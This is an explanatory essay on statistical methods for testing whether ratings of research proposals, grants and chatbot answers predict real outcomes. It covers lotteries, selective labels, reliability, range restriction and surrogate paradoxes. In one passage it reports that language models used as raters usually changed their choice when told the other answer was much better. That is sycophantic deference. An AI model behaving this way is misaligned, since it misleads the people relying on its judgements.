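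A computer calculates the improvement that the laboratory uses as its outcome, but people still decide when to stop a run, which version of the trained system to score, and whether the idea or the machine caused a crash. Someone who knows that a proposal was popular may give it a second chance that an unpopular one would not get. The laboratory therefore asks a person who rated none of the proposals to replace the proposals' titles and ratings with code numbers, and to withhold the key until all the scores are final. Staff may still recognise a proposal from its method, so the laboratory also writes down its rules for stopping, restarting and scoring.

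### When only approved items get a result

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether an AI system could make better decisions than its loan officers. If the AI would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the company could check the repayment record to see which of them was right, but it had no such record for loans that the AI would have granted and an officer had refused. D'Amour credits a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues with naming this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case.

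Missing outcomes can leave the success rate of the whole pool almost unknown. Suppose the laboratory ran only its 60 favourite proposals and 30 of them improved the system. Those results are consistent with a success rate for the whole pool anywhere from 5%, if none of the other 540 would have worked, to 95%, if all of them would have. At 95%, the staff's favourites would have done worse than the proposals they passed over.

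Missing outcomes can be estimated from similar items that were approved only if such items exist. A panel that never funds proposals below a certain score has no funded proposals in that range to use. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. The problem is worse when the records are incomplete, as when a judge notices something about a defendant in court that never enters the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can then give only a range of possible answers. A single answer requires assuming that approval depended on nothing relevant outside the records and that every kind of case had some chance of approval. A lottery over all 600 proposals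 makes both assumptions true by design.

Research on grant ratings often lacks outcomes for unfunded applications. Wang describes an earlier study that tested whether disagreement between reviewers predicts citations. It could follow only the 227 funded applications out of 2,063. Applications with one enthusiastic reviewer and several doubtful ones were the most likely to be missing. Researchers sometimes adjust the correlation between ratings and outcomes for the narrow range of scores among funded projects, but the adjustment requires assumptions about the unfunded ones.

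Earlier selection can also affect data that appear unselected. One of Wen and Liu's tasks uses published measurements of biosensors, engineered proteins that react to a particular substance. The original researchers used a model to choose which variants to make in the later rounds. Ranking those variants by the number of changes in each scored 0.73, where 1 is a perfect ranking, without any new measurements. An agent could have done well by exploiting the earlier choices. Wen and Liu therefore took their held-out variants only from the first round, before the model had influenced the selection.

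When a lottery is impossible, differences between decision-makers may help. If one loan officer is lenient and another strict, and applications reach them more or less by chance, the lenient officer's records show what happens to some borrowers the strict one would have refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this method but describes the assumptions needed for an exact answer as overly strong. The method also provides no information about applicants every officer would refuse.

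### Partial lotteries in research funding

Several research funders already choose some projects by lot. They mainly want to make decisions fairer or to spare panels from choosing between applications they cannot tell apart, but the draw also produces outcomes for projects a panel might have rejected. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes two common designs. Most funders that use lotteries reject applications below a quality threshold and draw at random from the rest. The Swiss National Science Foundation instead estimates a range for each proposal's quality. It funds proposals whose entire range is above the funding line, rejects those whose entire range is below it, and draws lots among the others.

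The Swiss design draws lots only among proposals near the funding line, whose ratings differ little. A draw among all applications above a quality threshold covers a wider range of ratings. At the British Academy, which gives small grants in the humanities and social sciences, about 60% of applicants pass the threshold and enter the draw. In a recent round it funded 19% of more than 1,200 applications, so each eligible applicant would have had roughly a one-in-three chance. The results of these grants could show whether the better-rated eligible applications did better, but not whether the 40% below the threshold were rightly rejected.

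The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, used both a jury and a lottery to choose projects for "Experiment!", its programme for risky ideas. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* describes the procedure, which the Foundation introduced in 2017. Staff made a shortlist of 80 to 120 applications, and members of an outside jury decided which were good enough to fund. The jury then chose the best 15 to 20, and the Foundation drew the same number by lot from all the eligible applications, including those the jury had chosen. According to Ulrike Bischler, who supervised the programme, 60% of the projects in each group led to publications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), a summary of a talk by Bischler, adds that patents, later funding and effects on careers were also very similar.

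Every project in this comparison received a grant, so the money could not explain a difference between the groups. Once the jury had removed the weak applications, its final ranking apparently added little. But publication is a crude measure of a project's value, and the groups were small. Even with 80 projects in each, a difference of 15 percentage points in the publication rate would be hard to distinguish from chance.

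If the ratings are informative, a lottery passes over some of the better projects. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder who knows exactly how ratings and quality are related can get the best expected result without randomising, and may get a worse one by randomising. The laboratory doesn't know this relationship, and it holds the lottery partly to learn it.

The rejected papers in Wang's study show roughly how much is lost by drawing lots. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year from among those it rejected, choosing the ones with the highest average scores would have selected papers 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than a lottery would. With only 1% more papers, the difference would have been 10.7 points. The advantage at 10% remained between about 5 and 10 points under three assumptions about the papers with no citation record. However, reviewers of conference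 papers can see the finished work, so people who rate proposals may lose less by drawing lots.

How much the laboratory loses by using a lottery depends on the correlation it is trying to measure. If ratings and outcomes follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.3, the outcomes of the 120 top-rated proposals would average 0.42 standard deviations above those of the whole pool. With a correlation of 0.1 the figure is 0.14, and with no correlation the laboratory loses nothing. If the ratings pass the check, the laboratory can still run the 48 or so top-rated proposals that the draw missed, so some of the loss is only a delay.

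A lottery may also change who applies. The British Academy's pool of applicants grew by about 70% after it introduced random allocation, although other things may have contributed. Researchers who expect a draw may submit ideas they would otherwise have held back, and raters would then score a different mix of proposals. In the first round, the laboratory can avoid this by announcing the lottery after the deadline for proposals.

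### When the resources produce the success

Even if every item has an outcome, a high rating may bring money or attention that improves that outcome. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a funding competition in which applicants just above the funding line later accumulated more than twice as much funding as those just below it. The two groups had nearly the same scores, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the gap. Winners had more resources for further applications, and losers tended to stop competing. A panel that looked only at later careers could take the gap as proof that it had chosen well.

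The effect of a grant on research output is less clear. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some grants by lottery among shortlisted applicants. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared winners with similar researchers who had lost the draw, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% credible interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). The grants could therefore have raised the number of publications by more than a third or reduced it by about a third. Philip Clarke, who worked on the study, called the results inconclusive in an announcement by HERC, a health economics research centre at Oxford. The sample is small because the lottery awarded only three to eleven grants a year, according to the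 Volkswagen Foundation.

To find out whether a rating picks better projects, an organisation has to give projects with high and low ratings the same resources and compare their outcomes. Comparing funded projects with unfunded ones shows the effect of the money instead. The laboratory therefore gives all 120 proposals the same amount of computing, the same help from engineers and the same number of restarts. Some ideas might have needed twice as much computing to succeed, and these will count as failures. That is appropriate here because the laboratory is deciding which proposals should get a standard full-scale run, so the test should offer what a selected proposal would receive.

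### Adaptive budgets in Autonomous Science Bench

Giving every item a full budget is expensive, so an organisation may want to stop the ones that begin badly. It then won't know what those items would have achieved with a full budget. Wen and Liu propose a way to estimate this for AI agents that will one day have to share a physical laboratory.

In five of their six tasks, the agent orders measurements that other researchers have already made and published. The computer returns the recorded values, so the same agent can attempt the same task twice without using laboratory time. It receives a limited and changing quota of measurements in one attempt and the full budget in the other. The limited attempt produces a history of the agent's choices and results, and the full attempt shows whether an agent with that kind of history succeeds when it has enough resources. Wen and Liu would train a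 statistical model on many such pairs.

In the physical laboratory, the model would compare how likely an agent's history is for an agent that would succeed with a full budget and for one that would fail. If an agent started with a 50% chance of success and its first results were three times as likely for an agent that would succeed, its estimated chance in that attempt would rise to 75%. Before each round, the scheduler would give full quotas to agents whose estimated success rate across all tasks was above a fixed threshold, starting with the highest, as capacity allowed. It would distribute any remaining measurements where they were most likely to improve the choice of the best agent. If an agent completed a task on a full budget, its actual result would replace the estimate.

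Wen and Liu have not yet evaluated this scheduler. They assume that partial attempts will relate to full attempts in a physical laboratory as they do in recorded data, where measurements never fail and the agent can order only designs that somebody has already tested. Until someone checks this assumption, the estimate of full-budget success is also a proxy. Wen and Liu plan to report the estimates alongside the outcomes they observe, which would let others compare the two.

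The hypothetical laboratory can't replay its computing runs, but it can record how each of the 120 proposals is doing after a tenth of its run and then let them all finish. This gives it an early result and a full result for every proposal, including the unpopular ones. In later rounds, it could decide which runs to stop early based on how often runs with poor early results had eventually succeeded. The comparison would be less reliable if researchers planned their work differently when they expected a short run. An AI agent may well do so when it learns its quota, so there is good reason to run it twice instead of cutting one attempt short.

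### When the same results are used again and again

Even a well-measured outcome loses its value if people keep testing new ratings on it. Suppose the staff ratings show no relation to the 120 outcomes. People might reasonably suggest leaving out the harshest rater, using the median score instead of the average, or using the ratings only for cheap proposals. If the laboratory tried 20 independent formulas that predicted nothing, and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The best of the 20 would have an average correlation of about 0.17 with the outcomes, which is as strong as anything the laboratory could reasonably hope to find. Variations on the same ratings are not fully independent, so the real figures would be somewhat lower.

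Once analysts have looked at the outcomes, those outcomes are no longer fully held out. The simplest remedy is to collect fresh outcomes for every new formula. Computer scientists have also developed ways to reuse the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced the "reusable holdout", which lets an analyst explore one set of data freely but use the held-out set only through an algorithm that limits what it reveals.

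The protection comes from limiting how much the analyst learns from the held-out data. Ten yes-or-no answers, for example, can form only 1,024 sequences, so an analyst whose next step depends only on those answers can end with at most 1,024 formulas. A threshold strict enough for 1,024 tests would account for all of them. An analyst who sees exact correlations learns much more from each answer and can fit a formula to chance patterns in the data much faster.

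*The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a stricter version of the reusable holdout that returns only yes or no, whereas the reusable holdout also releases estimates of statistical significance. It recommends forming ideas on separate data and using the held-out set to confirm them before publication. It also notes that the reusable holdout can tolerate only a limited number of bad hypotheses, and that this limit grows with the square of the size of the held-out set. The 120 computing runs are a small dataset for these methods, which work best with large ones.

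The laboratory therefore uses proposals from earlier years to settle its formula for combining staff scores. The person who holds the key to the code numbers releases the 120 outcomes only after the formula and the gate are written down. If the rating fails, the staff can study the results and design a better one, but they have to test it on new proposals from the next lottery.

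## Measuring how closely the rating tracks the outcome

Once the laboratory has fixed its formula and its gate, it can open the 120 results and compare them with the staff ratings. Suppose the correlation is 0.30. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because 120 is a small sample and random noise in the computing runs will have hidden part of the relationship. The correlation across the whole pool may also be a poor guide to how well the ratings track results among the best-rated proposals, which are the only ones that would normally get a run.

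### Plotting the results

The laboratory should start by plotting the proposals, with ratings along the bottom and outcomes up the side, because very different patterns can produce the same correlation of 0.30. Outcomes may rise steadily with ratings, or the low-rated proposals may fail while all the others do about equally well. In the second case, the ratings would help the laboratory reject the worst proposals but not choose its 60 favourites, because the staff can't tell a good proposal from an excellent one.

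Pearson's correlation, the usual measure, depends on the actual values, so one extreme result can change it a lot. If 119 proposals showed no relation, and one more had a rating three standard deviations above average and an outcome ten standard deviations above average, the correlation would be about 0.18. A rank correlation, usually Spearman's, depends only on each proposal's position in the two rankings. For the same 120 proposals, it would be about 0.02.

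Rank correlation is safer when the rating scale is rough, since the step from 3 to 4 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. It also works better when outcomes rise with ratings but not in a straight line. However, it places a breakthrough only one rank above the next-best result, however large the difference. If the laboratory mainly hopes for a few very large improvements, Pearson's correlation suits it better, although it is less stable. The laboratory should choose one as its main measure in advance and report both. A wide gap between the two often means that a few extreme results should be inspected individually.

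The top of the plot needs the closest look, but only about 12 of the 120 results come from the top-rated tenth. If ratings and outcomes follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.30, those 12 should average 0.53 standard deviations above the pool, but chance alone could move that average by about 0.54 in either direction. In a later round, the laboratory could draw half of the 60 top-rated proposals and one in six of the rest. This would still take 120 runs, but 30 would come from the top tenth, reducing the margin to about 0.34. The laboratory would then have to weight each result in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, or the top-rated proposals would count too heavily in the overall correlation.

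### How uncertain the correlation is

A different draw of 120 proposals would have produced a different correlation. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Chance errors in a correlation are lopsided, because it cannot go above 1 or below −1. The statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by converting the correlation with a function called the inverse hyperbolic tangent, or atanh. On the converted scale the errors are roughly normal, and their size depends only on the number of items, *n*. The interval on that scale is

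atanh(*r*) ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3)

and the ordinary hyperbolic tangent, tanh, converts its two ends back into correlations. For the laboratory, atanh(0.30) is 0.310 and the margin is 0.181, so the interval runs from 0.128 to 0.491 on the converted scale and from 0.13 to 0.45 as correlations.

The rating is therefore very unlikely to be useless, but it could be anywhere from weak to fairly good. If the correlation is 0.13, the higher-rated of two proposals has the better outcome about 54% of the time. If it is 0.45, that rises to about 65%. The laboratory would need about four times as many results, or 480, to halve the width of the interval, which would then run from 0.22 to 0.38.

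A weaker rating would be harder to judge. If the laboratory had found a correlation of 0.1, the interval would run from −0.08 to 0.27, so the rating could be either harmful or useful. The laboratory would need about 385 results for the interval around an observed correlation of 0.1 to exclude zero.

Fisher's formula also assumes that the results are independent. If one team submitted ten of the proposals and its code had a fault, all ten might fail together, and the sample would contain less information than its size suggests. The laboratory can instead use a bootstrap, which means drawing teams at random from its own data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the correlation for each artificial sample. It does this a few thousand times and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the correlations.

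### Noise in the outcome and in the rating

The laboratory might run the same proposal twice and get different results, because training usually starts from random values. Two raters may also score the same proposal differently. Both kinds of noise pull the observed correlation towards zero. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that is not noise. If the errors are random and unrelated to each other, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the rating's reliability and the outcome's reliability.

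The laboratory can estimate the reliability of its outcome by repeating some runs with new random starting values and fresh test questions, then correlating the first and second results. If that correlation is 0.6, dividing the observed correlation of 0.30 by √0.6 gives a corrected correlation of 0.39 between the staff ratings and noise-free outcomes.

The laboratory should not also correct for noise in the rating. That correction would show how well the staff's opinions, measured perfectly, would predict outcomes, but the laboratory has to allocate computing runs using the noisy scores it actually has. Noise in the outcome is different because it only makes the benefits of a good choice harder to see. A test run that goes badly by chance doesn't make the proposal less valuable.

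Correcting for noise in the outcome doesn't increase the benefit the laboratory can expect, though, because noise-free outcomes vary less than measured ones, which exactly offsets the higher correlation. If measured improvements have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the top-rated tenth should beat the pool average by about 0.53 points, whether the laboratory uses the measured correlation of 0.30 or the corrected 0.39 with its smaller standard deviation. The correction is mainly useful for comparing the correlation with one from a study whose outcomes were more or less noisy.

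The corrected correlation also depends on a reliability estimate that may be uncertain. If the laboratory repeats only 30 runs, a reliability estimate of 0.6 has an interval from 0.31 to 0.79. The corrected correlation could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.54, even if the uncorrected correlation of 0.30 were exact.

The laboratory can reduce noise in the rating by averaging the scores of several raters. If one rater has reliability ρ, the average of *k* raters has reliability *k*ρ/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), by the Spearman–Brown formula. Four raters with a reliability of 0.5 each have a combined reliability of 0.8. If the laboratory's uncorrected correlation of 0.30 came from one such rater per proposal, using four would be expected to raise it to about 0.38. Eight would raise it only to about 0.40, and no number of raters could raise it above about 0.42.

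These reliabilities are realistic for people who judge research proposals. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, analysed reviewers' preliminary scores for 2,076 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. *The effect of the scale of grant scoring on ranking accuracy* gives a typical range of 0.2 to 0.5 for single reviewers. It also finds that using more than about five points on a scale adds very little accuracy, so the laboratory would do better to add raters than to let them score in decimals.

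Low reliability limits how strong a correlation any comparison can show. If one reviewer's ratings have a reliability of 0.34 and the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation could not exceed about 0.45, even if the reviewer's underlying judgement predicted the true outcome perfectly. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out that the same limit applies to anyone who tests an AI system by comparing its scores with those of human reviewers. A system could therefore be better than the reviewers and still agree with them poorly.

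Averaging removes only the errors that raters don't share. If all the staff are impressed by confident writing, averaging four ratings won't reduce that error. The laboratory could also make the scores more reliable by choosing raters who think alike, but the scores wouldn't necessarily predict outcomes better. Erosheva and colleagues note that funders may seek reviewers with different expertise, accepting less agreement in the hope of better decisions.

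### How stable people's ratings are

The formulas for noise treat a rating as a stable opinion plus a random error. Two studies from 2026 question whether the people who supply preference data for AI training always have a stable opinion.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better AI answer in each of 20 pairs, as paid raters do when companies collect training data. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them it was the one they had chosen, and asked for their reasons. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%), an effect psychologists call choice blindness. One participant, who had chosen an answer explaining Lucifer's link with the planet Venus, praised the substituted answer as specific and accurate, though it claimed that Lucifer is a planet.

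The 91% figure is weaker evidence of unstable ratings than it appears. In 34.5% of the swaps, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so they may have remembered their choice and either missed the swap or not bothered to mention it. Only 21% gave reasons that fitted the substituted answer, and 35.5% wrote something too vague to match to either. Wu did not ask anyone to judge the same pair again, so we can't tell how often they would have changed their minds. The results do suggest that asking raters to explain their scores is a poor way to check them, because people can readily explain a choice they never made.

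Using language models as raters might not solve the problem. Wu tried a similar deception on 15 models, and nine almost always noticed it. But when Wu described a model's choice correctly and then said the other answer was much better, the median model changed its choice in 91% of cases. Newer models may behave differently.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same material more than once in PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these pairs, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the person giving it has no real opinion on the question.

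Some of the inconsistent scores were easier to understand. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which a reasonable person could see as balanced or as evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. Those proportions describe only the inconsistent ratings; in about four-fifths of the PRISM pairs, people came within 15 points of their earlier score.

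Raters' inconsistency was also related to the scores they gave, so averaging may not remove its effect. In PluriHarms, a second collection of ratings, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system would be. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Random noise would not shift scores in one direction like this, and the standard correction doesn't account for such a shift. Part of the link may arise because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better AI models.

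Experienced reviewers also change their minds. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024), 83 grant reviewers scored short summaries of invented proposals, then scored them again two weeks later. The test-retest reliability of the overall score was 0.61 for an outstanding proposal and 0.00, 0.53 and 0.62 for three flawed ones, though only 26 to 30 reviewers scored each flawed proposal twice. Because each figure covers a single proposal, it measures whether the harsher reviewers were still harsher two weeks later, not whether each reviewer would rank a set of proposals in the same order again.

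The laboratory can test a rater's consistency directly by giving them some of their earlier proposals again after a few weeks, without the previous scores. It has to do this before anyone sees the outcomes, so that nobody can use inconsistency as an excuse to drop a rater whose scores failed to predict those outcomes. The test can identify noisy raters, but passing it doesn't show that a rater is good, because a consistent rater may be consistently wrong.

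### Restricted range and the dispute over NIH scores

If the laboratory had run only its 60 favourites, it would have found a much weaker relation between ratings and outcomes, a problem statisticians call range restriction. Among the top-rated tenth, the standard deviation of the ratings is only about 41% of its value in the whole pool, while the other influences on the outcome, including luck, vary almost as much as before. A correlation of 0.30 across all 600 proposals therefore shrinks to about 0.13 within that group. With 60 results, the confidence interval would run from −0.13 to 0.37, and the laboratory might wrongly conclude that its staff cannot predict outcomes.

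Range restriction is central to a long-running argument about whether NIH review scores predict research output. NIH's review panels score applications, and the agency converts the scores into percentiles, with low numbers for the best. A 2015 analysis covered more than 130,000 grants that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that, in this analysis, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents.

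Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH by then seldom funded anything worse. Within that group, scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in citations, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant from the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

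The 15% difference in average citations and the correlation below 0.1 can describe much the same relation. Grants in the full data averaged 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations, or only 0.08 standard deviations. The percentage is relevant to a funder that cares about total output over thousands of grants, but the low correlation means that an applicant can predict little about one project from its score.

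Researchers also disagree about which range of scores matters. Fang and colleagues focus on applications near the funding line, where a small difference in score decides who gets money. They found that grants with a percentile of 2 or better received significantly more citations than those with worse scores, but they found no such difference among grants from 3 to 20. They suggest that reviewers could identify the best fifth of applications, and the funder could then choose among them at random or according to its priorities. The data cannot be used to decide whether to have reviewers at all, because they include no outcomes for the applications that reviewers rejected.

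A standard correction for restricted range can't reliably estimate the missing part, because it assumes that the same straight line continues through the whole pool. Applied to the figures from Fang and colleagues, it would raise the correlation from 0.09 to about 0.4. But their line falls by 9.6 citations for each percentile point, so it would reach zero citations at around the 45th percentile and predict negative citations after that. The true line must flatten somewhere, but we can't tell where from funded grants alone. Erosheva and colleagues also warn that corrections for restricted range can give biased estimates of reviewers' reliability, because peer review probably violates the assumptions behind them.

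A few funded grants do have poor scores, and *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* argues that these exceptions help research of this kind by widening the range of scores. However, someone chose to fund these grants for a reason, which can bias the comparison. In the 2015 analysis, about 1% of the grants had percentiles worse than 50, and among these, worse scores went with more citations, probably because NIH staff had picked unusually promising projects that the panels had underrated. In *What does peer review know?*, Clancy describes a broader comparison by Park, Lee and Kim, which found differences that were not enormous between a group of proposals above NIH's normal funding line and a group entirely below it. Since the group above the line included the very best-rated proposals, the comparison cannot show whether scores distinguish between proposals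 close to the line.

Range restriction can also lower the measured agreement between reviewers. An earlier study had 43 reviewers score 25 proposals that NIH had already funded, and it estimated the reliability of their scores at zero. Other writers then cited it as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues found a reliability of 0.34 over the full range of their own NIH data, but the estimate fell to zero when they kept only about the best-rated two-thirds of the applications. Part of that drop comes from the method, because they selected applications by the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Even so, a reliability estimated over one range shouldn't be used to correct for noise in another.

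About half of NIH's institutes used to set paylines, which are score thresholds for funding, but in November 2025 NIH (2025) announced a move away from them. Directors now weigh scores alongside priorities and budgets. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), open for comment until 13 October, criticised paylines for overemphasising numerical scores. More discretion may improve funding choices, but it will make the scores harder to evaluate from funded grants alone, because more of the reasons for funding will lie outside the score.

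When the hypothetical laboratory chooses 60 of 600 proposals, the relevant correlation is 0.30, provided the plot doesn't flatten at the top. If the laboratory later has to choose ten of those 60, it should expect the ratings to help much less.

### What the rating adds to simpler information

Ratings reflect the writing as well as the idea. If well-written proposals also tend to have better outcomes, ratings could predict outcomes even if the staff learned nothing from the ideas themselves. A partial correlation tests for this by measuring whether ratings still correlate with outcomes among equally polished proposals.

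The laboratory first needs a separate measure of polish, perhaps from an editor who judges only the writing. It then uses polish to predict both the ratings and the outcomes, each with a straight line, and correlates what the two predictions leave unexplained. Suppose polish has a correlation of 0.5 with the rating and 0.2 with the outcome. The partial correlation is

(0.30 − 0.5 × 0.2) / √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.2²)) = 0.24

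with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.40. Most of the rating's predictive power is therefore separate from polish. If polish had instead had a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, the partial correlation would have been zero, and the laboratory could have replaced its raters with the editor.

The 2015 analysis of NIH grants included a similar check for reputation. Famous scientists may receive both good scores and many citations, so scores could predict citations even if panels judged only the applicants' publication lists. Among grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 19.6% fewer citations. The figure fell to 15.2% after adjustment for the applicants' publication records, and to 14.8% after further adjustment for career stage, earlier grants, institution, gender and ethnicity. The panels apparently saw something in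 the applications that was not in the applicants' records, although no list of controls can cover every advantage of being well known.

A fall in the partial correlation doesn't always count against the rating. Clear thinking tends to produce clear writing, so removing the effect of polish may also remove some real information about the idea. Errors in the editor's scores, on the other hand, leave part of the effect of polish in place. If the laboratory has no other measure of polish when it allocates runs, the plain correlation of 0.30 describes how useful the ratings are. The partial correlation of 0.24 becomes more relevant if the laboratory could obtain the editor's scores cheaply, or if it expects researchers to improve their writing without improving their ideas.

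### Groups that the overall figure can hide

The laboratory already had a reason to analyse human and AI proposals separately, given the findings of Si and colleagues. The following cases show how much it could miss by calculating only a single correlation for the whole pool. Each case has equal numbers of human and AI proposals, and scores vary equally within each group.

| Correlation among human proposals | Correlation among AI proposals | Difference between the averages | Correlation for the whole pool |
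|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.40 | None | 0 |
| −0.20 | −0.20 | AI proposals two standard deviations higher on both rating and outcome | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | AI proposals one standard deviation higher on rating and one lower on outcome | 0.04 |

If higher ratings go with better outcomes for human proposals but worse outcomes for AI ones, the ratings can look useless overall. If one group has much higher ratings and much better outcomes, the ratings can look good overall even when they rank the proposals within each group in the wrong order. They then show only which group is better, which the laboratory could have learned from the label. In the last case, which is closest to what Si and colleagues found for the averages, the staff rank each group reasonably well, and the laboratory could recover most of the lost information by comparing proposals only with others from the same source.

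Raters can create groups too. If only one or two members of staff rate each proposal, a proposal assigned to a harsh rater gets a low score whatever its quality. The laboratory can reduce this problem by assigning proposals to raters at random and comparing each score with the average score given by the same rater.

Correlations within groups are less precise because each group contains fewer proposals. With 60 proposals from each source, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.59, so the laboratory could tell 0.40 from −0.40 but not from 0.20. If it also divided the proposals by team, subject and computing cost, it would have groups of five or six, and some of them would show strong correlations by chance. It should therefore decide which groups to compare before it sees the results, and include only those for which it would be willing to use the ratings differently.

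## Testing whether raising the rating raises the outcome

The laboratory's correlation of 0.30 measures item-level agreement but not intervention-level agreement, which is how far changes that raise the rating also raise the outcome. The two can differ because a writing course, for example, may raise ratings without improving the ideas.

Medical statisticians make the same distinction. They measure individual-level association by comparing patients within a trial to see whether those with better values on a proxy also live longer. They measure trial-level association by comparing many trials to see whether treatments that improve the proxy more also extend life more.

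The evidence an organisation needs depends on how it uses the rating. A laboratory that only chooses among proposals already written can rely on item-level agreement between ratings and outcomes. A company that trains a chatbot to earn higher ratings changes the answers, so it needs to know whether the changes that raise ratings also help users.

### The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly than patients with few, so in the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs that suppress the beats, expecting to prevent deaths.

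The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports the results for 1,498 patients randomly assigned to one of two such drugs or a placebo. Patients could enter this comparison only if a drug had suppressed their extra beats in a preliminary phase, so the treatment was known to improve the proxy. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

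The individual-level association was real, and doctors could have confirmed it in any number of patients without learning that the drugs were dangerous. A doctor who saw a patient's extra beats disappear would have had good reason to think the drug was working. But extra beats are partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them doesn't repair it. The usual explanation for the additional deaths is that the drugs can trigger fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm.

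### The surrogate paradox

In medicine, a proxy is called a surrogate, and statisticians call a result like CAST's a surrogate paradox. In a surrogate paradox, higher values of the proxy are associated with better outcomes, yet an intervention that raises the proxy makes the outcome worse.

The same arithmetic applies to research proposals. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory picks 100 proposals by lottery, offers coaching in proposal writing to the researchers who wrote them, and compares these proposals with 100 others. It carries out all 200 and counts how many in each group improve the system.

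| | High rating | Low rating | All proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without coaching | 20 of 50 succeed (40%) | 10 of 50 succeed (20%) | 30 of 100 succeed |
| With coaching | 24 of 80 succeed (30%) | 2 of 20 succeed (10%) | 26 of 100 succeed |

In both the coached and uncoached groups, a highly rated proposal is 20 percentage points more likely to succeed than a low-rated one. Coaching increases the number of highly rated proposals from 50 to 80. Applying the uncoached group's success rates to the new ratings gives a prediction of 36 successes, but the laboratory gets 26. Coaching lowered the chance of success by 10 percentage points at every rating because it took time that researchers would have spent on pilot experiments.

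If the coaching had improved only the prose, 30 proposals would have moved from low to high ratings, but the total number of successes would have stayed at 30. The laboratory would have paid for coaching that didn't improve outcomes, and its ratings would have become less informative.

The average rating and the average outcome can also move in opposite directions even when ratings and outcomes move together for every proposal that changes. A new template might raise the ratings of many routine proposals a lot and their results a little. It might also lead a few applicants with unusual proposals to drop the part that would have produced a breakthrough, lowering those proposals' ratings somewhat and their results enormously. The average rating would then rise while the average outcome fell.

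### What a single experiment can show

A randomised test of a change such as coaching needs more data than measuring item-level agreement does. Suppose coaching raises ratings by half a standard deviation. If outcomes followed the laboratory's correlation of 0.30, they would rise by 0.15 standard deviations. With 60 full-scale runs in each group, the 95% margin on the difference in outcomes is about ±0.36 standard deviations, so the laboratory could not distinguish this gain from no gain or from moderate harm. It would need roughly 700 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, and more if it assigned whole teams to coaching.

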